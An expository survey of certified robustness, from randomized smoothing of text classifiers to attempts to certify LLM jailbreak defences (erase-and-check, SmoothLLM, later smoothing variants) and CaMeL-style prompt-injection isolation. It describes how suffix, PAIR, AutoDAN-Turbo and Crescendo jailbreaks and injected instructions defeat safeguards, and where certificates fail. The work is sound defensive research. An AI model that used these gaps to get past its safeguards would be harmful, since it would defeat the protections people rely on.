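All the smoothed classifiers in the table use RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer similar to BERT. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by the average number of certified edits, counting misclassified texts as zero. RanMASK's figures cover substitutions only.

| Task | Average words | RoBERTa alone | RanMASK | Fixed 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
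|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, rating from one to five stars | 134 | 69.3% | 57.2% / 0.6 | 58.6% / 0.8 | 57.0% / 1.0 | 56.2% / 0.8 |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9% / 2.3 | 88.3% / 2.4 | 88.0% / 2.9 | 88.1% / 2.8 |
| SpamAssassin, spam or not | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% / 5.1 | 97.8% / 5.0 | 97.7% / 6.3 | 96.9% / 12.4 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% / 4.8 | 98.2% / 4.9 | 97.9% / 5.7 | 95.1% / 10.7 |

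Smoothing works best where many words in a text point to the same answer, as in spam. Star ratings depend on finer distinctions, and the smoothed classifier loses about 12 points of accuracy on them in exchange for certificates that cover an average of one edit. AdaptDel's smoothed IMDB classifier is more accurate on unaltered reviews than Jia and colleagues' network, 88% against 81%. But its certificates cover about three arbitrary edits, while the network's cover replacing any or all words with listed synonyms, so neither guarantee includes the other.

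Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The gain is smaller than this figure suggests, because allowing one more edit, at any position and with any word, multiplies the count by about ten million. Their certificates have up to a 5% chance of being too large, fifty times the risk that Cohen and colleagues accepted for images. Certifying an IMDB review with AdaptDel took about three seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

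### A paraphrase that keeps the meaning

Suppose a review reads "The film was a delight from start to finish", and someone rewrites it as "I enjoyed every minute of it". A person would give both the same label, but the sentences have no words in common. A synonym certificate covers word-by-word substitutions, so it doesn't cover this rewrite, which has six words instead of nine. Po-Sen Huang and colleagues stated that their specification doesn't include paraphrases.

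Under edit distance, the rewrite takes nine edits (six substitutions and three deletions). A higher deletion rate can't solve this. If two texts share no words, the only random copy they can have in common is a blank one. A certificate covering both would need more than half of the copies to be blank, so the classifier would give the same answer to every text of that length.

Paraphrases that keep some of the original words are nearly as hard to certify. Suppose a rewrite replaces 120 of a review's 200 words. For p¹²⁰ to exceed one half, the deletion rate must be above 99.4%, which leaves the classifier about one word per copy on average. Longer texts are also reduced to about one word per copy if 60% of their words change. The spam certificates cover about 12 edits in 228 words, or roughly one word in twenty.

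Real attacks already make changes that the certificates don't cover. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones, reduced AdaptDel's accuracy on 200 IMDB reviews from 86% to 48.5%. The same attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 94% to 10%, so smoothing helped considerably even where it gave no guarantee.

Edit distance can also treat texts with opposite meanings as close. Inserting "not" into "this film is good" takes one edit and reverses the meaning, so a certificate of radius 1 for either sentence would guarantee that the classifier mislabels one of them. Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A better threat model would list the texts with the same meaning, but that raises the specification problem again.

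By 2026, pre-trained text classifiers of practical size could be certified, but only through voting and only against a few edits. *S-GBT* (2026), among others, still uses synonym lists as its threat model, which allows many more changes but only replacements of words with listed synonyms. The largest certified edit distances are for spam, where they matter least because a spammer can write a new message.

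## Whether language-model safeguards can be certified

A text classifier chooses from a short list of labels, but a language model can write anything. To stop it from giving harmful answers, developers train it to refuse some requests and add filters that check prompts or answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer past these safeguards. A certificate against jailbreaks would be a proof that

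for every prompt x′ in a stated set S, the system's answer to x′ is not harmful.

There are four obstacles to proving this:

- Nobody has a formal definition of harm, which is the specification problem that worried Christiano and Shah. Researchers use stand-ins, such as a list of refusal phrases or a second language model acting as judge. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the probability that the model does not output the word "sure".
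- Prompts are open-ended. An attacker has no need to hide the changes from a person, so they can be longer than the request itself.
- Answers are long. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a small change at the start can alter everything after it.
- The models are far too large for the methods that pass bounds through a network layer by layer.

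Researchers have therefore certified something narrower, usually a yes-or-no decision to flag a prompt or refuse it.

### Erase-and-check

The clearest proof comes from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their method, erase-and-check, deals with attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. It needs a safety filter that labels any text harmful or safe. When the attacker can add tokens only at the end, it works like this:

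1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flagged any of these texts, flag the prompt.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, but an attacker gets the request past it by adding 12 tokens of nonsense to the end. When erase-and-check removes those 12 tokens, it recovers the original request, which the filter flags. The same argument works for any ending of up to d tokens. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible endings of 20 tokens, and the proof covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter.

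If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, the method has to try removing tokens from those places too, and the number of runs grows quickly. These are the totals for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives:

| What the attacker may add | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
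| Up to 20 tokens, scattered anywhere | more than 10²⁰ |

The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter flags, so it can be measured without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller transformer that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests, a result still compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%.

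A filter that flagged everything would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so false alarms matter just as much. Removing words can make a harmless prompt look harmful, as when "How do I kill a process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill". When words were removed only from the end, the filter passed at least 97% of harmless test prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. These figures may be better than an ordinary user would see, because ChatGPT had written the test prompts and DistilBERT had been trained on shortened harmless prompts.

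With DistilBERT, checking for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in a prompt took 0.3 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor. Checking for scattered tokens took 4.6 seconds for up to four tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of attacks that added up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, in under 0.03 seconds, but it has no certificate.

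The proof assumes that the attacker's prompt contains the original request word for word. If the attacker rewords the request so that the filter misses it, the certificate doesn't apply. Edit-distance certificates have the same gap with paraphrases.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

A month later, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. They had noticed that changing 10% of the characters in the nonsense prompt endings found by automated searches could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and collects the model's answers. A judge labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer from the majority.

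The proof rests on an assumption that Robey and colleagues call k-instability, which is that an attack works until at least k characters of its ending have changed, and then always fails. Let α be the chance that the random changes disarm a single copy. It follows from k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the ending. The chance that the vote stops the attack is then

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N.

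For example, suppose a prompt has 168 characters, the last 95 of which are the attacker's, and SmoothLLM changes 16 characters in each copy. If changing 8 of the attacker's characters is enough to make the attack fail (k = 8), it fails on about 78% of copies, and a vote among ten copies stops it about 99% of the time.

The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption hasn't been proved for any model, and taken literally it is probably false for most attacks. It requires every ending that differs from the attacker's in k or more places to fail, so one other working ending of the same length could refute it, and Kumar and colleagues describe automated searches as an endless supply of such endings. The formula needs only the weaker claim that random changes disarm the attack, but that too is an observation about known attacks. If the changes disarm only 20% of copies, a vote among ten stops the attack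 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single changed copy.

SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of nonsense endings from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models, to below 1%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request to be more persuasive. Using N copies requires N times as many runs of the model, though two copies were enough to cut the success rate of nonsense endings on Vicuna from 98% to 14%. The random changes also make ordinary prompts harder to read. Changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

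### Measuring the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after k changes. They don't. On Llama 2, the success rate of nonsense endings fell gradually, close to the curve

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is the number of changed characters. The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks still succeed however many characters change. PAIR had a slower decline and a higher floor, because its effect depends on the meaning of the prompt and not on exact characters.

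Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack still works with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. To show how a company might use this, they set ε = 5%, read k = 6 off the curve, and recommend ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping an attack. By their formula, the changes in this example would make the attack fail on at least 93% of copies, and three copies would stop it more than 98% of the time, so the number of copies matters much less than whether ε is right.

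The definition of ε applies to each attack separately, but the curve used to measure it is an average over many attacks. Suppose that 5% of altered copies succeed on average. If every attack survives alteration 5% of the time, a vote over the copies stops nearly all of them. If one attack in twenty survives every time and the rest never do, the vote never stops that one. Because the average is the same in both cases, it can't support a guarantee for each attack.

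They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, and they tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters. Anyone using the method on another model or against another attack would have to measure the curve again.

### Hiding tokens from the model

In February 2026, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues, appeared to offer a much stronger result. They hide random tokens of the user's text, as RanMASK does, and take a vote on whether to refuse. They trained Llama-3-8B to cope with the missing tokens. With 70% of tokens kept, attacks using nonsense endings succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 84.2% without a defence. They report certificates that cover an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

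Their proof doesn't support those certificates. Let ρ be the share of copies in which none of the changed tokens is visible. The proof shows that the answer is stable if the winning side's lead in the vote is more than 2(1 − ρ), but the theorem and the program that computes the radius use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. For example, if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. A model that reacts badly to that token could give the wrong answer on all of those copies and lose the vote.

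A certificate is valid only if more than half of the copies contain none of the changed tokens. The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows, even with a unanimous vote. Cheng and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much of its ability the model keeps.

| Tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
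|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 tokens | 1 token |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 tokens | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 tokens | 0 |

Some of the reported figures are too large even for the mistaken formula. With 70% of tokens kept and 100,000 copies, that formula allows at most seven tokens, about half the reported average of 14.6. The text and the tables also give conflicting results for SmoothLLM. The measured drop in attack success doesn't depend on the proof, so it may still be real, but it is evidence only about known attacks. The full set of certificates took about 450 GPU hours.

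### Repairing the altered prompt

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which replaces SmoothLLM's random typing errors with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combined the two in a method that scrambles some characters and words, rewrites the text to repair it, and then takes the vote.

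They prove that the vote leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses each altered copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the model has to refuse each copy at least 89% of the time. This requirement comes from a theorem about majority votes, which doesn't show that a model will refuse that often. To connect refusals to the amount of scrambling, Lin and colleagues assume that the refusal rate rises at least in proportion to the share of text altered. They call the rate of increase a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only sets an upper limit on change, so it can't guarantee that the refusal rate rises.

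The experiments compare several defences on the same models. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna and accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that learns and combines persuasion strategies.

| Defence | Nonsense endings | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
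| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, best version | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, best version | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify keeps nearly all of the model's usefulness, while erase-and-check and SmoothLLM lose about half of it. But AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeed 38% of the time, so the theorem's condition can't have held for many of those prompts. The success rate was 1% on Llama 2 and 31% on GPT-3.5. Answering with ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

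### Text and pictures together

Some models accept pictures as well as text, and a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be hateful together. Separate certificates for the picture and the text are not enough, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the model's decision about the pair. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a joint certificate for an attacker who adds tokens to the text and alters the picture within a Euclidean ball.

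One method for prompts that combine a picture with text adds Gaussian noise to the picture and randomly replaces some of the added tokens. As in ordinary randomized smoothing, the proof requires finding the worst classifier that fits the observed votes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* had solved this for text by ranking the possible noisy texts and filling a quota from the ranking, which is a version of the knapsack problem. Many noisy texts tie in the ranking when there is only text, but Gaussian noise on the picture breaks the ties and reduces the joint problem to finding a single number.

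Delattre and colleagues tested LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter for pictures with text, on memes that it flagged only when given both the picture and the text. On 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average certificate covered about three added tokens. With one added token, the average certified radius for changes to the picture was 3.76, which is very large for image classifiers.

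The reason is the decision rule. Ordinary smoothing certifies that the winning answer keeps its majority. Here the certificate guarantees only that the filter still flags more than 0.0046% of noisy copies, a threshold that Delattre and colleagues took from the earlier work on text. For the picture alone, the radius is

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

where p is the share of copies flagged before the attack and τ is the threshold. With σ = 1, an example that the filter flags in half of its copies has a radius of zero under a majority rule and 3.9 under this one. An example that it flags in only 1% of copies still has a radius of 1.6.

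To use the guarantee, an operator would have to block any input for which the filter flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies. For an input at that threshold, the operator would need about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flagged. Certification with just 10,000 copies took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics processor. Many harmless memes might also exceed such a low threshold. The proof appears sound, and attacks designed for the smoothed filter didn't break it. But those attacks, within the certified limits, brought the average share of copies labelled safe to about 74%, enough for an ordinary majority vote to label the input safe.

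If the attacker could replace existing tokens instead of adding new ones, the joint certificate covered 0.33 tokens on average. Changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a larger certificate would sometimes be wrong.

### Conversations

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. If a system is guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least p in each turn, whatever happened before, the guarantee over k turns is pᵏ. With p = 0.95, that is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. A 90% guarantee over twenty turns requires a p of about 0.995.

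Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to slow this decline. They group conversations by similarity and use one safety rate for staying in a group and another for moving between groups. In their example, this raises the guarantee over twenty turns from 12% to 24%, which is still too low to be very useful. They also prove that, without assumptions of this kind, the safety of some systems does decline as fast as pᵏ.

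The certificate covers an attacker who changes a few characters in each message, with a standard limit of five. It doesn't cover Crescendo, the kind of threat that motivated the work, in which an attacker leads a conversation step by step towards a harmful request. Liu and colleagues ran Crescendo-style attacks on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the models stayed safe at rates above the certified minimums. This is encouraging, but it falls outside the proof. The safety rates also come from samples of 100 per group, while the theorem requires rates that hold for every conversation and every permitted attacker. Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for such rates, but in many practical settings it gives a guarantee of zero.

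### What deployed safeguards rest on

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are among the strongest safeguards in use, are filters trained on artificial examples generated from written rules. According to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026), the safety claims for these filters, including the production version Anthropic described in 2026, rest entirely on red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break a system. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on the filters mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming". That is a serious test, but, as with image classifiers, it can't rule out attacks nobody tried. Kezins and colleagues knew of no earlier formal proof that any such filter enforces its rules.

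Researchers tried to certify filters they had trained themselves from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They could not bound the output of a whole transformer, so they examined only its last layer, which turns a list of internal values into a harm score. They collected those values for 10,000 toxic texts, drew boxes around them, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. The calculation is exact and very fast because the score depends on a weighted sum.

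In every configuration, a box contained points that the filter would pass as harmless. Kezins and colleagues present this as proof of safety holes, but the method adds little to ordinary testing here. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002, far below the thresholds for flagging, so any box around them was bound to contain a counterexample. Other points in the boxes may match no possible text. The Llama filter caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, but a single box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would have covered a small part of what the filter has to recognise.

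### Guarantees from system design

Another group of researchers limits what the model can do instead of proving properties of the model itself. They work on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a file store. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. If the surrounding software prevents those instructions from causing certain actions, the model doesn't have to detect them.

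The leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as an email, and extracts the values the plan needs. It can't use tools or give the planner instructions.
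3. An interpreter runs the plan. It attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it, and checks the labels against a written policy before each use of a tool.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design mathematically and proves noninterference, which means that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that passes the check for trusted data. In its example, the policy for sending email requires a trusted subject and body, so nothing an attacker writes in an incoming message can change the subject or body of any email the agent sends.

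Noninterference holds for injected text of any length or wording, and for language models of any size, because the proof treats the model as a black box. It also avoids the problem of defining harm, since the policy concerns where data came from and where it may go, which people can write down exactly.

But the proof is only as useful as the policy. In the email example, the policy allows the recipient's address to come from the untrusted message, so an attacker could have the intended email sent to the wrong person. A stricter policy would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from replying to an address it finds in a message. Untrusted text can also influence choices that the plan leaves open. If the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a false date can trigger the payment. And if a user asks for a summary of a misleading web page, the summary may be misleading too.

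The design offers no protection when the user is the attacker, because it treats the user's request as trusted. It therefore doesn't replace safeguards against jailbreaks.

The software can also fall short of the mathematics. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a simpler language built for security. In systems where several agents exchange messages, an injection can also pass from one agent to the next.

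*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks for agents and 629 security test cases. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on it than defences that filter the available tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions, and the loss of usefulness was fairly modest.
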